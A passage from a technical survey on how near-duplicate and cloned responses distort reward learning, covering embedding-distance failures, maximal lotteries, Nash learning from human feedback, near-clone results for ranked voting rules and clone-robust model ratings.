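Berriaud and Wattenhofer observe that hard groups may lack the smoothness they want, and that groups nested at several scales could help. The later scheme by Berriaud and colleagues uses every distance threshold from zero to a maximum $\alpha$. At each threshold, it links any two responses whose distance is at most the threshold. Responses with the same links, counting each response as linked to itself, form a class. In the simplest version, every class gets equal weight and divides it equally among its members. A response's final weight is its average weight over all the thresholds.

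A near-clone is almost the same distance from every other response as the original is, so the two fall into the same class at nearly all thresholds, and moving a response slightly changes the average only slightly. The links change only at thresholds equal to a distance between two responses, so the weights can be computed exactly. Because the scheme uses only these distances, the number of dimensions has no separate effect.

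Smoothness weakens the correction. In the London example, each response is its own class at thresholds below 0.55, and responses are grouped by town from 0.55 to 0.77. With $\alpha = 0.77$ and all thresholds counting equally, they are grouped by town over only 29% of the range, so Brighton's weight falls from 60% to 52%, compared with about 45% under the Voronoi weights. The developer could count the thresholds between 0.55 and 0.77 more heavily, but would then need to know roughly where the right cutoff lies.

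The leak also remains for different answers that are less than $\alpha$ apart. If a set contains only x and y, $\alpha/2$ apart, they form one class at half of the thresholds. Adding a clone of x then cuts y's weight from 50% to 42%.

Berriaud and colleagues mention preference learning as a possible use, but they are mainly concerned with people who flood news feeds with variants of one message. They prove a limit on the total weight of such a campaign that depends on how far the variants lie from the promoted post, but not on how many there are. The limit is loose, because with 100 original posts and all thresholds counting equally, it rules nothing out unless every variant lies within $\alpha/20{,}000$ of the promoted post. In their simulations of random feeds of 30 posts, however, the campaign's share levelled off as they added variants, whereas with equal weights it approached 100%.

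In another simulated feed, the scheme also reduced the weight of six similar posts from independent users, because distance alone can't tell a campaign from real agreement. This is a serious problem in a news feed, but it matters less in a reward fit, where copies of a response don't count as votes for it.

### Which responses count as close

All these schemes rely on a given measure of distance between responses. For text, this is usually the distance between embeddings, which can be small even when two responses have opposite meanings.

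Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested software that uses a cosine cutoff to decide whether two texts have the same meaning. Two instructions that differed only in whether to "withhold" or "administer" a study drug when participants report chest tightness had a similarity of 0.96. The system Frias audited had a cutoff of 0.60 and missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test, which included negations, weakened obligations and altered quantities. A filter for redundant documents, with a stricter cutoff of 0.95, still dropped the disagreeing document in 20% to 90% of cases, depending on the embedding model.

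A similarity of 0.96 corresponds to a distance of 0.28. If an annotator picks the safe instruction 95% of the time, its reward is 2.94 higher than the other's. The constant $K$, which limits how fast an annotator's reward can change with distance, must then be at least 10.5, compared with 2 in the earlier examples. Part of the bound on how much a near-duplicate can change the rewards is proportional to $K$, so a few pairs like this weaken the guarantee for every response.

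Embeddings do contain some information about such reversals. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words, so a score that is sensitive to wording rates the reversal as closer to the original. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that kept equally many of the original words, the two best models gave the paraphrase the higher similarity 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the best cutoff shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how many words the texts shared, so no single cutoff worked well. These results come from only 80 pairs of texts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

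This difference in wording may also explain a result in *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025). For a headline about a polar bear study and obesity, most of the embedding models tested failed to place a paraphrase closer to the original than a negated version. Chatbot responses are often several paragraphs long, which probably makes them harder still. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) reports that negating or otherwise altering a full-length text changes its embedding less than doing the same to a short sentence.

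Embeddings also often miss differences in numbers. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, one question asked who owned over 15% of a company, and the answers gave Alice a stake of 20% or 5%. They checked whether the question's embedding was closer to the correct answer's embedding than to the wrong one's. It was closer 54% of the time, against 50% by chance, averaged over 13 models and 18 versions of the dataset with different number formats. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the model used in the Paris study, scored 53% on the main version. The best single result was 74%, from a model built on a large language model and tested on numbers such as 0.8.

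Deng and colleagues measured whether an embedding matches a number to a question, not how far apart it places the two answers. An embedding could separate 20% from 5% and still fail to identify which is "over 15%". Their results are therefore weaker evidence of false near-duplicates than Frias's, though they give little reason to trust an embedding with doses or prices.

To address the problem, *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes an embedding model on examples of negation and hedging that a language model produced. It is unclear whether such fixes work on unfamiliar text. Frias tried an automatic test of logical implication, which scored 0.83 on the original texts but 0.53 on texts written separately, where 0.5 is chance.

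When the distance is unreliable, sharing weight is much safer than merging. If a developer merges the two drug instructions into one response, they get the same reward, and the fit no longer reflects the annotators' preference for the safe one. If the two only share weight, each keeps its own comparisons and its own reward, and the error affects only how much the pair counts as an opponent for other responses.

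A developer could also measure closeness from people's choices instead of from the text. Delemazure proposes two such measures for elections: the share of voters who rank some other candidate between the two, and the average number of candidates ranked between them. The two measures can disagree about which pair is closer. In an example with ten voters and 100 candidates, one pair is adjacent for nine voters but has 98 candidates between them for the tenth. Another pair has one candidate between them for four voters and none for the other six. The first pair is closer by the share of voters, but the second is closer by the average number of candidates.

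Both measures require full rankings, which preference datasets rarely contain. With pairwise data, a developer could call two responses close if they win about equally often against every other response, the property the robustness proof requires of near-duplicates. But a win rate based on 100 judgments has a standard error of up to five percentage points, and in many datasets each response has only one judgment. Using an embedding to find likely near-duplicates, then having annotators compare a sample of those pairs directly, would take fewer judgments. If annotators consistently prefer one response in a pair, as they presumably would with the two drug instructions, the embedding has wrongly grouped two different answers.

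## Voting rules and equilibrium methods that are unaffected by exact clones

Every weighting scheme needs a distance between responses, and distances based on embeddings are unreliable. Some methods instead use only the rates at which responses beat one another. An exact clone has the same win rates as its original, so such a method can handle it correctly even if nobody notices that it is a copy. Near-duplicates are harder because a small difference in win rates can change the result of a close contest.

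### The majority-margin game

The majority margin of one response over another is the share of annotators who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second:

$$M(y,z) = p(y \succ z) - p(z \succ y).$$

Imagine two players who each name a response without knowing the other's choice. The first player receives the margin of their response over the other player's, and the second player loses the same amount. Both may choose at random. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution $p$ over responses that never loses on average, whatever distribution $q$ the opponent uses:

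$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } q.$$

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, trace maximal lotteries to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. At least one maximal lottery always exists, and linear programming can find it efficiently. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery gives that response all the probability. Otherwise, it has to divide the probability among several responses.

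The earlier counterexample with three types of annotator has no such response, because a beats b by 28 percentage points, b beats c by 28, and c beats a by 10. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so a and c get 42.5% each and b gets 15.1%. Each of the three wins exactly half the time against an opponent drawn from this lottery.

The maximal lottery differs from the Borda score mainly in that it supplies its own comparison distribution, whereas the Borda score depends on how the responses were sampled. No response wins more than half the time against the maximal lottery's distribution.

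Adding c′, an exact clone of c, leaves the probabilities of a and b at 42.5% and 15.1%. Any division of c's 42.5% between c and c′ gives a maximal lottery, because every opponent does equally well against either of them. Adding a hundred copies would also leave the probabilities of a and b unchanged, whereas a single copy put b ahead of a under the standard reward fit.

The result extends to clones in the voting sense, which voters rank next to each other but may not value equally. Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries satisfy composition consistency, meaning that the clones together keep the same total probability and the lottery divides it among them as it would if they were the only candidates. They also prove that, under mild conditions such as continuity, maximal lotteries are the only method that satisfies both composition consistency and population consistency, which requires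 that a lottery chosen by two separate groups of voters is still chosen when the groups merge. No method without lotteries can have both properties.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same game to policies. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that annotators prefer a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$. The training goal is

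$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

A margin is twice the win rate minus one, so both games have the same solutions. Halpern and colleagues note that the ideal policy is a maximal lottery when there is one prompt, a finite list of responses and no penalty for leaving the reference policy. With a real language model, developers approximate the solution by self-play, in which the policy trains against opponents generated from its earlier versions.

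Annotators often choose between near-duplicates at random, because they have to pick one even when they are indifferent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning still leads to the maximal lottery if indifferent annotators choose at random. Their random choices add equally to both sides, so the margin doesn't change. This requires the developer to randomise which response appears first, since an indifferent annotator may otherwise tend to pick the one on the left.

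Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one annotators will prefer. With enough data and flexibility, the preference model can fit each pair separately. Comparing one pair more often then doesn't make the predictions for other pairs less accurate, whereas it does when each response has only one reward. A real network has limited capacity, so training may still improve accuracy on common pairs by reducing it on rare ones.

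The developer can't simply tabulate margins from the raw comparisons, because most pairs of responses have no comparisons. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) count a pair that nobody has compared as a tie. This is reasonable for a leaderboard, where most pairs of models have many votes, but for responses it could undo the protection against clones. Suppose annotators have compared c′ with a and c but never with b. The table would record c′ as tying with b, although the original c loses to b by 28 points. Since c′ also beats a and ties with c, no response beats it, and a's probability falls from 42.5% to zero. A preference model that generalises from c to c′ would avoid this, but the result would then depend on how well the model recognises similar texts.

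Maximal lotteries are also worth considering for a reason unrelated to clones. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang on worst-case loss, the furthest a policy's average value to annotators can fall below the best achievable. When annotators choose nearly deterministically, maximal lotteries have almost the smallest worst-case loss possible for a method that uses only anonymous pairwise choices.

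### What a near-duplicate does to the lottery

Halpern and colleagues warn that an approximate clone can affect a maximal lottery no matter how close it is to the original. They are right, but this covers two effects that differ greatly in importance. The clone can change how the lottery divides probability between itself and the original, and it can change their combined probability.

The division of probability between near-duplicates can change abruptly. Suppose annotators are indifferent between c and c′, and c′ does exactly as well as c against b but beats a 56% of the time instead of 55%. Then c′ is never worse than c and is better against a, so c gets zero probability. The new lottery gives 41.2% to a, 17.6% to b and 41.2% to c′. If c′ instead beats a only 54% of the time, c keeps its 42.5% and c′ gets zero. An edit too small for most annotators to notice can therefore move all of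 the group's probability from one wording to the other. Users would hardly care, since they value the two wordings almost equally.

The total changed much less, falling by 1.3 percentage points in the first case and staying the same in the second. The second case illustrates a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues. If a new variant does no better than the original against any opponent, including the original itself, adding it doesn't change any other response's probability. The variant can be much worse than the original, so the theorem covers the colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, in which everyone ranked green just below red. With a maximal lottery, unlike with RLHF, blue still wins after green is added.

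When the near-duplicate is better than the original in some comparisons, a continuity argument applies:

1. Let $x'$ lie within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. By the earlier Lipschitz bound, their win rates against any third response differ by at most $K\varepsilon/4$, so their margins differ by at most $K\varepsilon/2$.
2. Take a maximal lottery for the enlarged set, and add the probability of $x'$ to that of $x$. The merged lottery might lose to some response in the original set, but by no more than $K\varepsilon/2$ on average.
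3. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, this possible loss shrinks to zero too. The merged lotteries can therefore only approach a distribution that loses to nothing, which is a maximal lottery for the original set.
4. If the original set has just one maximal lottery, the merged lotteries must converge to it. So the group's total and the probability of every other response approach their old values.

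The last step requires the maximal lottery to be unique. If exactly half of the annotators prefer a to b, every mixture of a and b is a maximal lottery, including an even split. A near-duplicate of b that beats a 50.1% of the time, or even 50.0001%, would receive all the probability. Brandl and colleagues point out that cases with more than one maximal lottery are rare. With an odd number of voters who all have strict rankings, the lottery is always unique, and otherwise an arbitrarily small change in the preferences can make it unique.

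Near-ties are more common than exact ties, and a small change in a near-tie can greatly change the lottery's probabilities. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3 and model 1 to model 3, all by 60 points. Spanish-speaking users have the same first two preferences but prefer model 3 to model 1 by 60 points. If 49% of the users speak English, model 1 loses to model 3 by 1.2 points and the lottery gives each of them a probability of 49.5%. If 51% do, model 1 wins by 1.2 points and gets all the probability.

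How close a near-duplicate must be to be harmless therefore depends on the margins in the candidate set. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 51% of the time. The lottery then gives each a probability of one third. Adding a near-duplicate of c that beats a 52% of the time raises b's probability to one half. No single distance is safe for all candidate sets, so even the totals meet only the weaker of the two versions of robustness applied earlier to rewards. When candidates are this evenly matched, sampling error from only 100 judgments per pair would also affect the lottery more than a good paraphrase would.

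### With a penalty for leaving the reference policy

In practice, Nash learning includes a penalty on the distance from the reference policy, as RLHF does. Halpern and colleagues describe a version that applies it to both players, and report that the resulting game always has exactly one equilibrium. For a single prompt, the equilibrium policy satisfies

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{\,w(y)/\tau},$$

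where $w(y)$ is the average win rate of $y$ against responses drawn from $\pi$ itself, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. It has the same form as the ideal RLHF policy, with $w$ in place of the reward and $1/\tau$ in place of $\beta$.

The penalty removes the jumps. Two near-duplicates have almost the same win rate, so they end up with probabilities in almost the same ratio as under the reference policy. The equilibrium is unique even when the margins are tied, which means the totals no longer jump at a tie. It is also possible to say how close is close enough. Compare the equilibrium with a near-duplicate at distance $\varepsilon$ to the one with an exact clone that has the same reference probability. Then

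$$\sum_y \big|\pi_{\text{near}}(y) - \pi_{\text{exact}}(y)\big| \;\le\; \frac{K\varepsilon}{4\tau}.$$

This follows from subtracting one policy's equilibrium condition from the other's. The two win rates in any pair add up to one, so the terms for how each policy responds to the other cancel. This leaves the difference in win rates between the near-duplicate and the exact clone, divided by $\tau$, so a weaker penalty loosens the bound in proportion. With $K = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.1$, at most 2.5 percentage points of probability can move from some responses to others. The bound is the same for every candidate set, so the penalised game meets the stricter version of robustness, applied to the policy instead of the reward.

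However, the reference policy now affects how much clones matter. In the original cycle, with $\tau = 0.1$ and a reference policy that is uniform over a, b and c, the equilibrium gives them probabilities of 43.5%, 27.7% and 28.7%. If we add an exact clone of c and make the reference policy uniform over the four strings, the two copies of c rise to 39.9% together, and a falls to 31.3%. If the clone instead takes half of c's reference probability, the probabilities of a and b and the combined probability of the two copies of c stay the same as before. As with RLHF, a paraphrase in a language model splits the reference probability with the original response.

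The penalty also weakens the protection against inferior variants. The reference policy keeps some probability on a clearly worse version of c, which raises c's win rate because c beats that version. The theorem by Khalaf and colleagues therefore no longer applies exactly, though a strong policy will rarely produce the worse version.

### Almost-clones on ranked ballots

The three well-known voting rules that pass Tideman's test (instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method) have a similar weakness with near-clones. Delemazure examined it with the two measures of closeness described earlier: $\alpha$, the share of voters who rank another candidate between the two near-clones, and $\beta$, the average number of candidates ranked between them (unrelated to the $\beta$ in policy training). Both are zero for perfect clones.

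His strong requirement copies Tideman's. Removing either of two near-clones must not change the result, except that one may replace the other as the winner. Delemazure proves that no rule can meet it at any $\alpha$ or $\beta$ above zero if the rule decides two-candidate contests by majority. Three candidates and 1,001 voters are enough:

- 500 voters rank a, then b, then c.
- 500 voters rank c, then b, then a.
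- One voter ranks a, then c, then b.

Here b and c are perfect clones, and only the last voter separates a from b. If a wins, b should win once a withdraws, but c beats b by one vote. If b wins, c should win once b withdraws, but a beats c by one vote. If c wins, b should win once c withdraws, but a beats b by one vote. Every winner therefore leads to a contradiction. Adding voters to the two large groups brings a and b arbitrarily close together. Maximal lotteries also follow the majority when there are two candidates, so they fail too. This doesn't contradict the continuity argument, because the margins here shrink toward zero along with the distance, and the limit is a three-way tie.

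Since this requirement is impossible, Delemazure also tried a weaker one, which asks only that at least one of the two near-clones can leave without affecting whether the pair wins or which outsider wins. With four or more candidates, instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze all fail this as well, at any distance above zero. His example for instant runoff works as follows with 405 voters, of whom four place another candidate between a and b:

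| Candidates running | First choices | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | a 102, b 102, c 101, d 100 | d goes out, then c; a wins |
| b, c, d | b 202, c 101, d 102 | c goes out; d beats b by 203 to 202 |
| a, c, d | a 202, c 101, d 102 | c goes out; d beats a by 203 to 202 |

The pair wins only if both a and b run. When both are on the ballot, d has one fewer first-choice vote than c and is eliminated first. If either a or b withdraws, d gains two first-choice votes, so c is eliminated instead and its votes transfer to d.

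A single example shows the same effect for Ranked Pairs and Schulze. Candidate a wins when everyone runs, c wins if b is removed, and d wins if a is removed. Only 13 of the 2,026 voters separate a from b, but no margin in the other contests exceeds 12 votes.

These examples require very close contests. Suppose a rule handles perfect clones correctly. If the few voters who separate two near-clones didn't vote, the two would be perfect clones, and the rule would handle them correctly. So the rule can fail in the full electorate only if those voters change the result, either with both near-clones running or after one has left. This can't happen when every contest is decided by more votes than there are such voters.

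Delemazure's positive results concern elections with few serious contenders. With three candidates and no tie for first place, Ranked Pairs and Schulze meet the weak requirement at any distance, and instant runoff meets it if no more than a third of the voters separate the pair. With more candidates, Ranked Pairs and Schulze meet it if the number of voters is odd and the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it head to head, has at most three members. Delemazure cites evidence that large elections usually have a candidate who beats all the others, and that when they don't, the Smith set rarely has more than three members.

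Closeness in rankings differs from closeness in features. Red and green are perfect clones on the ballots although everyone prefers red. Two responses that annotators value equally can also be far apart in the rankings. Suppose the candidates include 60 wordings of a recommendation to visit Brighton, and each annotator ranks them consecutively, in random order. Any two wordings are then adjacent for only one annotator in 30, with about 19 other wordings between them on average. By Delemazure's measures, the pair is far from being clones, though the 60 wordings as a group fit Tideman's definition exactly. We therefore can't directly infer from Delemazure's theorems how a learned reward or policy will react to a paraphrase.

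Delemazure suggests studying randomised rules whose probabilities change only by an amount that depends on how close two candidates are. The bound above shows that the penalised version of Nash learning has this property for near-duplicates that annotators value almost equally. It would not cover pairs like red and green, which are adjacent on every ballot but far apart in value.

### Near-clones in real rankings

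Delemazure also measured how often near-clones occur and how often they matter, using three collections of rankings:

- 1,070 local elections in Scotland, with 3 to 14 candidates. After dropping incomplete ballots, he had between 43 and 2,905 rankings for each.
- 48 figure skating contests, in which 7 to 9 judges ranked 14 to 30 skaters.
- 2,581 small groups of five people, who each ranked four statements on a topic such as climate change. A language model had written the statements to summarise the group's opinions.

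No Scottish election contained perfect clones, but many had close pairs. Of the pairs that at most a fifth of voters separated by ranking another candidate between them, 99.4% belonged to the same party. Perfect clones appeared in 46% of the skating contests, because there were few judges and they mostly agreed.

The third collection is the most relevant, because people were comparing texts that one model had written from the same material. Perfect clones appeared in 36.5% of the groups, compared with 17.3% for random rankings of the same size. Some of the excess comes from groups whose members all gave nearly the same ranking, and we can't tell from rankings alone whether the adjacent statements said similar things.

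The table shows how often each rule broke the strong requirement. "Close pairs" are pairs that some voters, but no more than a fifth of voters, separate.

| Rule | Statements, perfect clones | Statements, close pairs | Scottish elections, close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0% | 15% | 6% |
| Ranked Pairs | 0% | 17% | 6% |
| Borda | 9% | 29% | 16% |
| Plurality | 9% | 27% | 16% |

(Delemazure gives these as success rates, although the caption of his table describes them as failures. Instant runoff scores 1 for perfect clones there, and it can't fail on those.)

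Instant runoff and Ranked Pairs failed far less often than Borda and plurality, even in cases their guarantees don't cover. They did worse with the statements than in the elections. This fits the argument about decisive voters, because in a group of five, a close pair is one that a single person separates, and one person often decides the result. No rule failed on close pairs in the skating contests, because most of them had a clear winner.

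The Borda row matters most for reward learning, because the standard fit ranks responses by their Borda scores. Removing one of two perfect clones changed the Borda result for 9% of 1,240 pairs. This is one of the few measurements of how often clones matter when people judge text from a language model. The 9% figure probably overstates the problem for large datasets, where results don't depend on just five people. It might also understate the problem, because one answer can't appear ten times in a set of four statements.

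All four rules generally met the weak requirement for at least 90% of pairs. Instant runoff broke it less often for pairs of statements that nobody ranked next to each other (3%) than for pairs that two in five people separated (5%). When two statements are far apart, one is usually a clear loser that can be removed without affecting the result. Delemazure concludes that the weak requirement may be too easy to satisfy to mean much in practice.

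### Ratings of models

Clones are also a problem for researchers who rank language models, since companies release many versions of one model and users submit many versions of one question. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) proposed comparing AI agents with maximal lotteries, partly because clones don't affect these lotteries. Nash learning uses the same solution.

Khalaf and colleagues computed a maximal lottery from votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). It put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was strongest on average but did less well in some languages. To make the lottery less sensitive to who votes, they proposed robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result over a range of mixes of users. When they allowed any mix of language groups, the lottery spread over several models. The gap between its win rates on the votes used to compute it and on held-out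 votes fell from about 6% to 2%. The same approach might make a maximal lottery over responses less sensitive to the choice of annotators, but it would need enough comparisons within each group.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested how repeated prompts affect ratings. They compared 17 models on the 500 prompts of arena-hard, a benchmark that selects prompts on which strong models differ, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rating, which like a Bradley–Terry reward reflects average results, dropped sharply once there were 250 extra prompts. Their own method is a game in which two players choose models and a third chooses the prompt, with a higher payoff for the third when the prompt separates the models. The equilibrium ratings stayed the same even with 500 extra prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro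 was also the judge, so its first place under these ratings is weak evidence of its quality, but the judge's bias doesn't explain why the copies changed its Elo rating and not the equilibrium ratings.

A repeat of the test used near-copies, with random noise of up to 0.01 added to each copied prompt's results. The equilibrium rankings changed gradually, even with 1,000 extra prompts, while the Elo rankings again became heavily skewed. This result is encouraging and parallels the continuity argument, but it comes from one benchmark and one kind of noise.

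The three-player game can have many equilibria, and choosing one brings back the problem with uniform reference policies. Liu and colleagues choose one by starting from a target distribution and following the equilibrium as they gradually weaken a penalty for departing from the target. If the target is uniform, an option that appears in $b$ copies beside a single rival starts with $b/(b+1)$ of the probability instead of a half. They therefore use a measure of entropy that accounts for similarity in payoffs, so that the target gives each group of copies an equal share. When they used ordinary entropy instead, repeated prompts changed the ratings.

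The copies in this experiment were prompts, which are more like voters than candidates. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of social choice theory, where a view held by more people should count for more. If thousands of users independently ask for help with the same kind of email, a developer may want the repetition to affect the rating. This objection doesn't apply to repeated responses because they aren't votes.

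*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids choosing a single equilibrium. It allows the players to coordinate, and rates each option by how much a player would gain or lose by switching to it. Among all the equilibria, the algorithm minimizes the largest of these gains, fixes the ratings that this determines, and repeats the process for the remaining options. Copying an option only duplicates an existing constraint, so no rating changes. The ratings also stay the same when an added option behaves like a mixture of existing ones. On the 18 tasks of the LiveBench benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first place, and each was especially good at a different task.

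Unlike a lottery, these ratings give every option a number, so they could in principle serve as a reward that exact clones don't affect. In the two-player margin game, a response's rating is its average margin against the maximal lottery, so it compares the response only with those the lottery can pick. In the colour example, blue would get 0, and red and green would both get −0.2, because each loses to blue by 60 to 40. Training a policy on these ratings would therefore not favour red over green, even though everyone prefers red.
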